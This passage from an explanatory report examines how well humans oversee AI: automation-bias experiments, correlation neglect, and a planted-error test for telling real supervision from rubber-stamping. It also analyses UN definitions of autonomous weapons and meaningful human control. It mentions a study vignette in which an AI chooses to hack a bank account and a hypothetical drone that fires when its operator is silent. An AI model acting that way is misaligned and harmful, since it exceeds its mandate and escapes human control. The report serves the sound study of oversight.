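|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions, which assume the model's ideal operator, were roughly right except for weak students with a strong system. Their share was almost four times as high as predicted because they relied too much on their own judgment of the rectangle. With the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to always follow its light. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability.

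These students used their influence and made the results worse. A factory that reported a human share of 46 percent would be shipping more defective items or scrapping more good ones than a factory that reported 12 percent, even though its oversight would seem more active.

In a second experiment, 30 weak students worked with two strong systems. The first weighted mistakes the same way as the students' scoring did. The second flagged items at the slightest sign of a defect, so it missed almost no defects but also flagged 65 percent of the intact items. The model predicts that people should rely far less on the second system, and the students did. Their own measured share of influence was 85 percent with the second system and 43 percent with the first. But they still gave their own impression too much weight when the second system showed green, even though the item was then intact 99 percent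 of the time.

Unlike most supervisors, the students had up to 30 seconds for each item and learned at once whether they had been right. A supervisor who cancels a drone's landing seldom finds out whether it would have gone wrong.

### Felt responsibility and blame

Supervisors' own ratings of how much they contribute may be only partly reliable. The students' ratings put the four pairings in the same order as the measured shares, and the students judged another person's responsibility in much the same way as their own. However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. A supervisor who hears that the software is excellent might therefore feel less responsible without doing anything differently.

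People who only read about an event judge it by different standards. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American volunteers stories about a hacked bank account. When a user asked an AI only to make money and the AI chose to do so by hacking, readers rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the user's role at 82 and the AI's at 62.

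Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack. Readers gave this human 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. Adding a developer who had skipped the security tests lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

The results suggest that blame is a poor indicator of influence, since people assign different amounts of blame for the same act depending on who performs it. They don't show how much blame a supervisor would get for missing a ten-second notice, because the humans in these stories mostly give instructions or carry them out.

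### Following bad advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

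People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent probability of changing an answer after AI advice. The probability peaked at 25 percent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a changed answer could be a correction or a mistake, and the survey dates from 2022, when most people had much less experience of AI than today.

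Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. For only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent, adjusted for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

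Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task to begin with, and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this result is doubtful. The number of trials in this analysis, 516 for the cadets, is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who keeps an answer in such a round isn't rejecting advice.

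People deferred to a machine far more often in a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 participants eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each that marked enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. It had warned them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but when it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time and their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent.

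It can be sensible to follow an adviser who knows more than you do, and nothing in the task showed Holbrook's participants that the robot's advice was uninformed. But they had only a fading memory to check that advice against, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. If being able to check advice also matters for drone landings, a supervisor who gets the camera picture with each request will resist bad advice better than one who gets only the words "clear ground".

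People don't always examine the evidence they have. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 36 people who supervised an AI agent that wrote computer programs. Some of the programs were correct, some failed visibly, and some had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many did check the code, but with generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem.

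### When agreement is only an echo

A supervisor who examines everything carefully can also go wrong by treating the machine's agreement as an independent second opinion when it isn't. Suppose one object in 1,000 near the airfield is hostile. The software flags 70 percent of hostile objects and 1 percent of harmless ones, and the operator, working alone, has the same rates. If only one of them has assessed an object and flags it, the probability that it is hostile is 6.5 percent. If both flag it on independent evidence, the probability is 83 percent.

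Now suppose the software and the operator judge from the same thermal image. Whatever led the software to mistake a bird for a drone will probably mislead the operator too. In the extreme case, the operator's flag adds no information, and the probability that the object is a drone stays at 6.5 percent. An operator who believes it is 83 percent and fires will hit something harmless about 14 times out of 15.

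This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. The figures in the example come from a medical case in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). The paper also works out the loss the mistake causes in general. It defines the overlap, λ, as the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has.

To see the effect, suppose the operator has to estimate how close an object will pass to the base. The *precision* of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the operator's observation and τ_A that of the software's, and let T be their sum. An operator who ignores the overlap then has an expected squared error of

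1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the error the operator would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. When all three precisions equal 1, the formula becomes 1/3 + 2λ/9.

| Overlap | Operator or software alone | Together, if the operator allows for the overlap | Together, if the operator ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
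| 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

When the operator's evidence completely overlaps with the software's, even an ideal operator cannot improve on the software's estimate. An operator who ignores the overlap does worse with the software than without it once the overlap passes 75 percent, because they count the shared evidence twice and adjust their estimate too far.

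More generally, Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps a person who ignores the overlap between the machine's information and their own, if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, advice from a weak machine does harm until the machine is good enough to make up for the double counting. They also prove that a machine that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a person who still ignores the overlap. They recommend training machines on what people tend to miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the person has already seen.

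This is theory, and no one has yet measured the overlap in real workplaces. Douer and Meyer's students made nearly the opposite mistake by giving too little weight to a machine that had separate information, so we can't assume in advance which way a particular supervisor errs.

### A test with planted errors

Suppose the drone company wants to know whether its supervisor, who answers 180 requests an hour, would stop a bad landing. It mixes old requests, whose right answers it now knows, into the ordinary work. The software's recommendation is wrong in some of them, as it was for the fenced lawn, and right in an equal number of similar ones. The supervisor knows that the company does this, but not when. The system discards each planted request after the supervisor answers it, so no drone acts on the answer.

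For a random tenth of the planted requests, the screen shows the camera picture and the battery level but no recommendation, to test how well the supervisor decides unaided. The company also logs how long each decision takes and whether the supervisor opened the camera feed. It repeats the test at 60 and 300 requests an hour, since someone who checks carefully on a quiet morning may stop checking when a headwind increases the number of requests.

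The logs suggest that oversight is nominal if the supervisor approves nearly everything, decides faster than anyone could read the evidence, or overrides the software no more often when it is wrong than when it is right. To interpret decision times, the company needs a benchmark, such as the time a careful colleague takes to open the feed and look at the ground. If that takes at least eight seconds and most approvals take three, the supervisor can't have looked before giving those approvals. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that the supervisor did look, because they may have been doing something else.

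The company may correctly reply that a good machine would also lead to high approval. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect supervisor approves 99 percent of its requests. The planted errors help distinguish the two explanations because they show what the supervisor does when the machine is wrong, even if that rarely happens in ordinary work. The table shows results that three imaginary supervisors might get with such software.

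| Supervisor | Approvals in ordinary work | Refusals of 59 planted errors | Refusals of 59 correct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every request | 99% | 59 | 0 |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses a random tenth | 90% | 6 | 6 |

The first two supervisors' approval rates differ by one percentage point, but their results on planted errors are at opposite extremes. The third has by far the most overrides and would score well on the human share, but refuses good and bad landings equally often. The test must include correct requests because a supervisor who refused everything would also catch all 59 errors.

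### Why 59

If a supervisor misses 5 percent of errors, the probability of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. A supervisor with a higher miss rate is less likely to catch them all. A perfect score on 59 errors therefore supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 5 percent. With 58 errors the probability would be 0.051, which is above the 0.05 cutoff.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if the supervisor misses none | Errors needed if the supervisor misses one |
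|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Missing one of 59 planted errors is still a good result, but it only shows with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 8 percent. The company has to choose the number of errors beforehand, because the 95 percent no longer holds if it keeps adding errors until the result looks good enough. If planted errors make up 2 percent of 180 requests an hour, planting 59 takes about 16 hours, or two long shifts. The company needs a separate set of 59 errors for each level of workload.

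### How planted errors differ from real ones

The calculation covers only errors like the planted ones, and these can be too easy because whoever designs them picks mistakes that people can recognise. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), for example, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant whose suggestions contained deliberate errors, such as bad spelling and grammar. If the company takes a sharp picture of a fenced lawn and changes the label to "clear", the supervisor can easily see that the software is wrong. Real errors are more likely to come from glare or shadow, which may fool the supervisor as well. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, which probably keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate.

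Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. A real bad landing often comes with other warnings, such as an odd battery reading or a call from a neighbour, which an old request planted in the queue may lack. Supervisors may also have learned to look where the software usually fails. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants who oversaw an AI that graded exams thought it important to check extreme cases, such as tests with zero or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worse on them. Someone with that habit, which may be a sensible one, would miss errors planted among the average tests.

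The best remedy is to build the planted errors from the software's own past mistakes, with the readings and messages that accompanied them. The company can then audit a sample of ordinary approvals to check whether the supervisor catches real errors about as often as planted ones. Few studies make this comparison. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled experiments on oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks.

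### With and without the human

A supervisor who catches most errors may still not improve the results. Suppose the software makes 10,000 requests and 100 of them are wrong. The supervisor catches 60 of the errors but also refuses 1 percent of the 9,900 good requests. The company has 40 bad landings instead of 100, but also 99 needless detours. That result is better if a bad landing can injure someone and a detour takes only a few minutes. It may be worse if every detour drains the battery of a drone that has nowhere else to land.

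The requests without a recommendation show whether the supervisor can recognise bad sites alone. If the supervisor can, but approves bad sites when the software calls them clear, the recommendation is keeping the supervisor from using that skill, and the company could ask for the supervisor's judgement before showing the recommendation. If the supervisor can't recognise bad sites with or without a recommendation, a different display won't help unless it adds evidence. Approving everything may then be the best this supervisor can do if the software is good, just as the weak students should have copied the light, but the company can't count the approvals as a safeguard.

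## Deciding what counts as one weapon system in law

An engineer can draw the system boundary wherever it helps to predict something, but a law on weapons needs one boundary for everybody, because legal duties apply to whatever falls inside it. Suppose a radar finds a target, a computer chooses it and a launcher ten kilometres away fires. Together the three may be an autonomous weapon, although none of them is one alone, because the radar can't fire and the launcher can't detect targets.

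States have been arguing about this line under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons they consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. In 2023 they asked it for elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both a binding protocol and a voluntary code. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block a text. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, one of the most prominent criticisms of the group is that this rule has let some participants hold up progress. The rule also helps to explain the wording, since states can agree to a vague phrase that each interprets in its own way.

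### The draft of December 2025

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system in three steps, then adds a clause to close an obvious loophole.

The system is a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. Earlier drafts had only "integrated". Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, warned that readers might take this to mean one physical unit, although a weapon's functions can be spread over several places. The radar, computer and launcher would then escape the definition because they stand in different fields. Adding "functionally" makes the test whether the parts work as one. Mexico's delegate called the phrase crucial for this reason in August 2026,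 according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). (The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition and doesn't treat them as official records.)

The term "functionally integrated" also excludes some equipment. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station. The station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station isn't part of the weapon.

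The system must also be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". The draft doesn't define these verbs. In ordinary use, a machine identifies a target when it recognises a tank as a tank, selects it when it chooses that tank over another, and engages it when it fires. The system must be able to do all three, so each verb narrows the definition. The version that the group discussed in September 2025 had only "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes whether to include "identify" as one of the most debated questions of that week. With "identify" included, a state could argue that its weapon falls outside the definition because an officer told it what a tank looks like. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selection as the core of the definition.

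Finally, the system does all this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". A human nearly always launches the weapon, but the phrase "in the execution of these tasks" means that launching doesn't count as intervention if the weapon then finds and attacks something on its own. The draft leaves unclear whether someone who watches and could cancel the attack, but doesn't, has intervened.

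Under the draft's escape clause, a system still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set its target parameters, such as "armoured vehicles inside this square". According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair added this clause when he restored "identify". Without it, hardly any weapon would count as autonomous, because somebody always determines in advance what it may attack. The person who sets the parameters is like the drone company's manager, who wrote the battery rule without having heard of drone 47.

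For every system inside the line, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that states should take to ensure this:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on the targets, duration, area and number of engagements
- mission parameters that the system can't significantly change without a human
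- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The number of systems counted affects how many attacks a limit on engagements allows. If a commander allows ten autonomous attacks per system, five drones may make ten attacks in total if they count as one system, or 50 if they count as five.

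### What the group adopted

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the chair called a "working characterization" so that nobody would take it for a treaty definition.

| Element | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The parts | "functionally integrated combination" | a combination of parts "operating together" |
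| The functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| The effect | No separate requirement | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The human's absence | No intervention "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| The human's role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |

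On 31 August, the chair proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with "operate together" as simpler language with the same meaning. United Nations transcripts from the next day show that delegations understood the change differently. Israel welcomed it because "functionally integrated" had seemed too broad, while South Africa liked it because the new wording covered functions that a weapon performs as part of a larger set of systems.

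Sari thinks the new phrase is broader. Engineers normally design a launcher to work with its missile, but a sensor can operate together with a weapon much more loosely, even for a single afternoon. The weather station might therefore now count as part of the weapon system. The chair's explanation is evidence of what he meant, but a court or a government lawyer will probably start from the wording, and Sari has the better argument there.

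The phrase about loss of life came out of a dispute over the word "lethal". The Republic of Korea and others wanted the definition to mention lethal force, since lethality was part of the group's mandate. Panama's delegate objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and asked what would happen if someone lost a limb to an autonomous weapon. Belgium feared that the definition would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones. The compromise depends on the words "capable of". According to United Nations transcripts, the chair explained just before the adoption that these words apply to everything that follows, including how the system engages. The definition therefore covers a drone with a warhead that can kill, even when it only destroys an empty truck.

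The chair also stated for the record that the definition doesn't depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals for such tests but didn't adopt them. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a weapon from the definition by labelling it defensive. Czechia had asked the group not to include systems that must react within seconds, such as missile defences and the devices that protect vehicles from incoming rounds. On the chair's reading, the definition covers such a system if it can do all three tasks alone and can kill.

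The wording on the human role changed too. Both the chair and Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgement", without "context-appropriate". In the December phrase, "human" applied to both judgement and control. In the new order it clearly applies only to judgement, so a state could argue that software may supply some of the control, though perhaps nobody intended this. Türkiye's delegate concluded only that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing law and doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

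The chair also removed a paragraph from the report on 3 September. Under that paragraph in the December draft, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that they couldn't use lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. Some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't fully reflect the progress of the talks, but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

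### When a human has already chosen the target

Negotiators bargained hardest over an exception that puts a system outside the definition when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The exception is meant for guided weapons that a soldier aims at one target and that then steer themselves to it.

Norway's delegate said his delegation understood the exception to cover, for example, a vehicle with a particular licence plate, or a convoy of tanks that someone has seen moving down a particular road. In its view, the exception doesn't cover three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, even though a human has chosen each of them. Nor does "enemy vehicles" describe a specific group, because the system would still have to decide which objects belong to it. In a statement on the last evening,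 the chair agreed that a category isn't a specific group, but said that a group is specific if the personnel identified it themselves, as with a particular formation.

Bangladesh, the International Committee of the Red Cross and several others preferred "group of specific targets" to "specific group of targets", so that a human would have to determine every member of the group. The chair deliberately kept the second wording, arguing that the word "group" would add nothing if each member had to be a target in its own right. A weapon may therefore choose the third tank in a convoy rather than the fifth and still fall outside the definition. The exception treats the choice of convoy and the choice of tank as one human decision, even though the machine makes the second choice and so determines which crew dies.

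A choice of target also becomes outdated. Ireland's delegate argued that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon stays in the field and the farther it travels. A convoy driving at 40 kilometres an hour is 80 kilometres away after two hours, perhaps in a town. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if the humans had also considered when and in what circumstances the attack would happen.

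The chair proposed "the moment of engagement", and nearly everyone found a problem with it. China's delegate pointed out that armies have used victim-triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can fix the moment of those attacks in advance, so the phrase would cover many weapons that aren't autonomous. Israel's delegate thought the only question was who determined the target. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances", but Singapore replied that a commander can anticipate circumstances but not determine them, since they also depend on the weather and the enemy. Singapore's point seems right, and its proposal to take the *anticipated* circumstances into account would at least have made an officer think about the town.

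### Five cases

The table applies the September wording and the chair's recorded reading of it to five arrangements. A *loitering munition* is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack.

| Case | Is it an autonomous weapon system? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One loitering munition that hunts for radar vehicles in a set area | Yes | Whether a human picked a particular vehicle |
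| A swarm that shares a target list | Yes if the drones compile the list, doubtful if people do | Whether separate targets on a list form a "specific group" |
| Separate sensors and launchers that software joins | Yes if the software can fire without approval | What the system can do, rather than the mode it is in |
| Decision support software that feeds a human-flown drone | No | The pilot fires |
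| A command network for a whole theatre of war | Doubtful as a whole | Whether any path from a sensor to a shot has no human on it |

A loitering munition seems easy to classify when its crew sets the characteristics of the target and the munition decides which vehicle fits. It is harder to classify if it also has a second mode, in which the operator marks one vehicle on a screen and the munition flies into it. Under the chair's statement that capability is what matters, the munition seems to be always covered, because it can choose a target without a human. Under the exception, it seems to be excluded whenever a human picks the vehicle. A lawyer could defend either reading. If the exception wins, the same munition is an autonomous weapon in some uses and an ordinary one in others, and a state would have to keep records of how its crews used each munition.

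Five drones in a swarm can form one system, since the definition allows for several weapons that operate together. If the drones build a shared target list from what their cameras see, they are covered. If an intelligence officer instead lists 12 vehicles in 12 villages, Norway's reading still covers the swarm, because the vehicles have no common place or time. This result is odd, since an officer who studied 12 vehicles one by one made more of the decision than an officer who pointed at a convoy. Mexico proposed to exempt any attack in which humans had determined "the specific target or targets", and under that wording the officer's list would have exempted the swarm. The adopted phrase doesn't clearly settle whether the swarm is covered in this case.

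Because the radar, computer and launcher are "operating together", they can count as one system without being physically joined. Whether that system is covered depends on the human's role. If the launcher can't fire until an officer approves each shot, the system can't engage without intervention and isn't covered, but it is covered if it fires unless the officer objects. The legal distinction is therefore between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, although Douer and Meyer's model gives humans the same share of the outcome in both positions. An air defence battery with a switch for automatic fire seems to be covered even while the switch is off.

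Decision support falls outside the definition because a single system must do all three tasks. Software that lists buildings for a pilot may identify every target and in effect select it, but the pilot engages it. This holds whether the pilot studied the building for an hour or followed the list within seconds. Any human intervention counts under the definition, however little it changes, so the airfield operator who approves everything without reading it would keep the airfield's guns outside the definition.

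SIPRI notes that the talks have historically covered weapons that select and attack targets once someone has activated them. Some participants argued that software for targeting decisions, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, raises similar concerns and belongs in the group's mandate. Drafts before December's would not have covered it. Australia's delegate said in August that the text wasn't meant to include decision support that passes information to an autonomous weapon. The December wording makes that exclusion less certain, because software that sends its target list to a pilot in the morning and to a loitering munition in the afternoon operates together with a weapon in the afternoon.

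This difficulty is greatest in the command network. Suppose it links 20 sensors, three analysis programs and ten launchers, and any sensor can be used with any program and any launcher, giving 20 × 3 × 10 = 600 possible combinations. A human approves the shot in some combinations but not in others, and the network may use a different one each time. Sari concludes that one can't always know in advance which combination will be the weapon system. If the word "capable" is read literally, every sensor in the network could count as part of a weapon system.

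This makes legal review harder in practice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British group takes its name, obliges states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons. Sari points out that these states might have to review equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, only because it may feed into one. Reviewing 600 combinations separately would be unmanageable. It seems more workable to look for the paths from sensor to shot that include no human, and to treat each as a weapon system inside the network. The reviewer would have to repeat the search whenever someone added a link or removed an approval step.

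### The American definition

The US military has its own definition in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (version of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The definition does not use the word "identify", mention loss of life or list components. It depends on what the operator does, however sophisticated the technology is.

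Unlike the UN text, the directive has a separate category for weapons that a human can monitor and stop. It also has one for *semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human has selected. This category includes some guided missiles that need no further help after launch, and it clearly resembles the UN exception. The United States had already drawn this line in its statement *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), which singled out weapons whose operator had not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group. So a weapon that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous will usually fall outside the UN definition, but one that it treats as human-supervised probably won't.

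### Who wanted what, and what they got

The United States has long resisted language that treats the machine as an actor. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), its delegation argued that machines aren't moral agents and that people remain responsible for their decisions when they use an autonomous weapon. It preferred "good faith human judgement and care" to "control", a choice that puts the focus on the commander's conduct rather than on their hold over the weapon. A commander who thinks hard before launching could meet this standard even if nobody could recall the weapon afterwards. The law already judges the decision to fire an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either, though a shell doesn't select its target after it is fired.

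According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the law of war applies fully to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for new limits. He added that such weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no obligations and isn't a step towards a treaty.

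On the other side, 42 states declared in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Austria's delegate told the September meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing. A few days earlier, Cameroon's delegate had given the main reason for wanting binding rules: designing and programming a system doesn't prove that a human controls it when it uses force.

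The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That wasn't enough, because the conference decides by consensus. The United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia raised procedural objections, as Esengo reported for the legal news service Jurist. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted.

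Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was also unenthusiastic. The mandate goes further than the last one because it asks for an instrument, not just its elements. But the same states will draft the instrument under the same rule, and they can reopen the definition because the September report expressly allows later changes. Until they finish, a government that buys a network of sensors and launchers has to work out for itself what counts as part of the weapon system.

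## Placing human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons

Once a government has settled what counts as the weapon, it has to decide who makes which decisions about it, and at what stage. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) notes that the path from the political decision to go to war to a single attack can be divided into 24 stages, of which only the last few are visible.

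Campaigners and many governments want *meaningful human control*, which means that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon's use to decide its effects. They disagree about who should have this control and whether early control can make up for a lack of it later.

### What each person can know

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley to look for enemy radar vehicles. Each decision below affects what the munition hits.

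| Decision | What the person can know | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | How often the software is wrong on test images | Where, when and against whom anyone will use it |
| Legal review | Test results, intended uses, where each mode leaves room for a human | Uses nobody planned; later changes to the software |
| Rules of engagement | The enemy, the kind of war, the risks the state accepts | Every particular attack |
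| Target type, area, duration, number of attacks | Maps, recent intelligence, normal traffic in the valley | Which vehicle, and who is near it |
| Launch | The latest reports and the weather | Whatever changes during the flight |
| Approval | What the camera shows now | What lies outside the picture; whether the intelligence behind it is current |
| Abort | The same picture, seconds later | Only whether to stop |

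People near the top of the table have plenty of time to decide but know little about the valley, while those near the bottom can see the vehicle but may have only seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the early decisions *prior control* and the late ones *real-time control*. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments. This works only if someone can later notice that an early decision no longer fits.

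Limits on area and duration can greatly reduce the risk of mistaken attacks with little effort. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles an hour drive through the valley, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a radar vehicle. In two hours, 400 vehicles pass and the software makes 0.4 mistakes on average, so the chance of at least one is about one in three. If the commander allows only half an hour, the average falls to 0.1 and the chance to about one in ten. Two hours at night, with 20 vehicles an hour, would be safer still. A cap of one attack would prevent any mistaken attack after the first.

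The commander can set these limits without understanding the software, but needs to know its error rate. The designers supply that figure, and it may not hold in this valley. Similarly, a legal review may no longer hold if engineers retrain the software afterwards. Oktenli's Lieber Institute article proposes that reviewers should be able to state, before a swarm flies, at what point a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. An update that moves that point would then call for a new review.

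Rules of engagement cover far more attacks than any later decision does, so the power to waive them matters too. Small Wars Journal describes a one-off test of a drone strike without human confirmation, although Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The drone's maker thinks the rules should change.

### The operator who ran out of time

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, describes a hypothetical case in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts the operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. Two seconds later, the drone fires without an answer, and the strike kills six noncombatants.

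Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a leading campaigner against such weapons, would say that no human controlled this attack. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), he ranks five arrangements from best to worst. In the first, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. In the second, a human chooses from a list of targets drawn up by software. In the other three, software selects the target. A human must approve it in the third, has limited time to veto it in the fourth, and is not involved in the fifth. For the best arrangement, Sharkey requires a person who knows the situation in the target area at the time, thinks actively about the attack, has time to weigh the target's importance against the likely harm to others, and can stop the attack quickly. Trabucco's operator had too little time, and hesitating did not stop the attack.

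Sharkey's conditions are so demanding that few artillery crews would meet them. He could reply that a shell, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't choose its target. But missile defences do choose their targets, and often leave their operators no time to deliberate. Anyone who accepts Sharkey's account in full has to give up some of these defences or make an exception for them.

The group Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, similarly wanted operators and planners to have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. It also wanted a human to start each attack by a positive action, and those responsible to be accountable afterwards. Trabucco objects that the law already requires the information, that a positive action for every attack removes the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability afterwards has no effect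 on how the system behaves. Her last objection is too hasty, because a commander who expects to answer for an attack will probably think harder about the area and the time limit, which affect what the weapon does.

Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the operator's control. She also considers the weapon's designers and the campaign planner, who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. She doesn't claim that control lies at any one stage, or that all the stages together amount to it. The philosopher Steven Umbrello goes further in *Coupling Levels of Abstraction in Understanding Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (2021), arguing that design choices and ordinary military planning can together keep even a fully autonomous weapon under meaningful human control.

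Looking at the whole life cycle shows that the most important decision in the scenario is what the drone does when nobody answers. Someone chose a design, or a permission, under which the drone struck if it got no reply. If it had treated silence as refusal, it would have held its fire and the enemy might have escaped. A designer or planner had weeks to make that choice, which was no longer open to the operator.

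Sharkey would rightly point out that whoever chose the default knew nothing of the six people. As with drone 47's landing, the machine was the decision-making unit for the shot itself. Umbrello's view is persuasive if the people who set the rule could foresee the situations it would apply to. In the scenario, they apparently authorised strikes in remote areas without considering what should happen at the edge of such an area.

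### Reasons, and a person who understands

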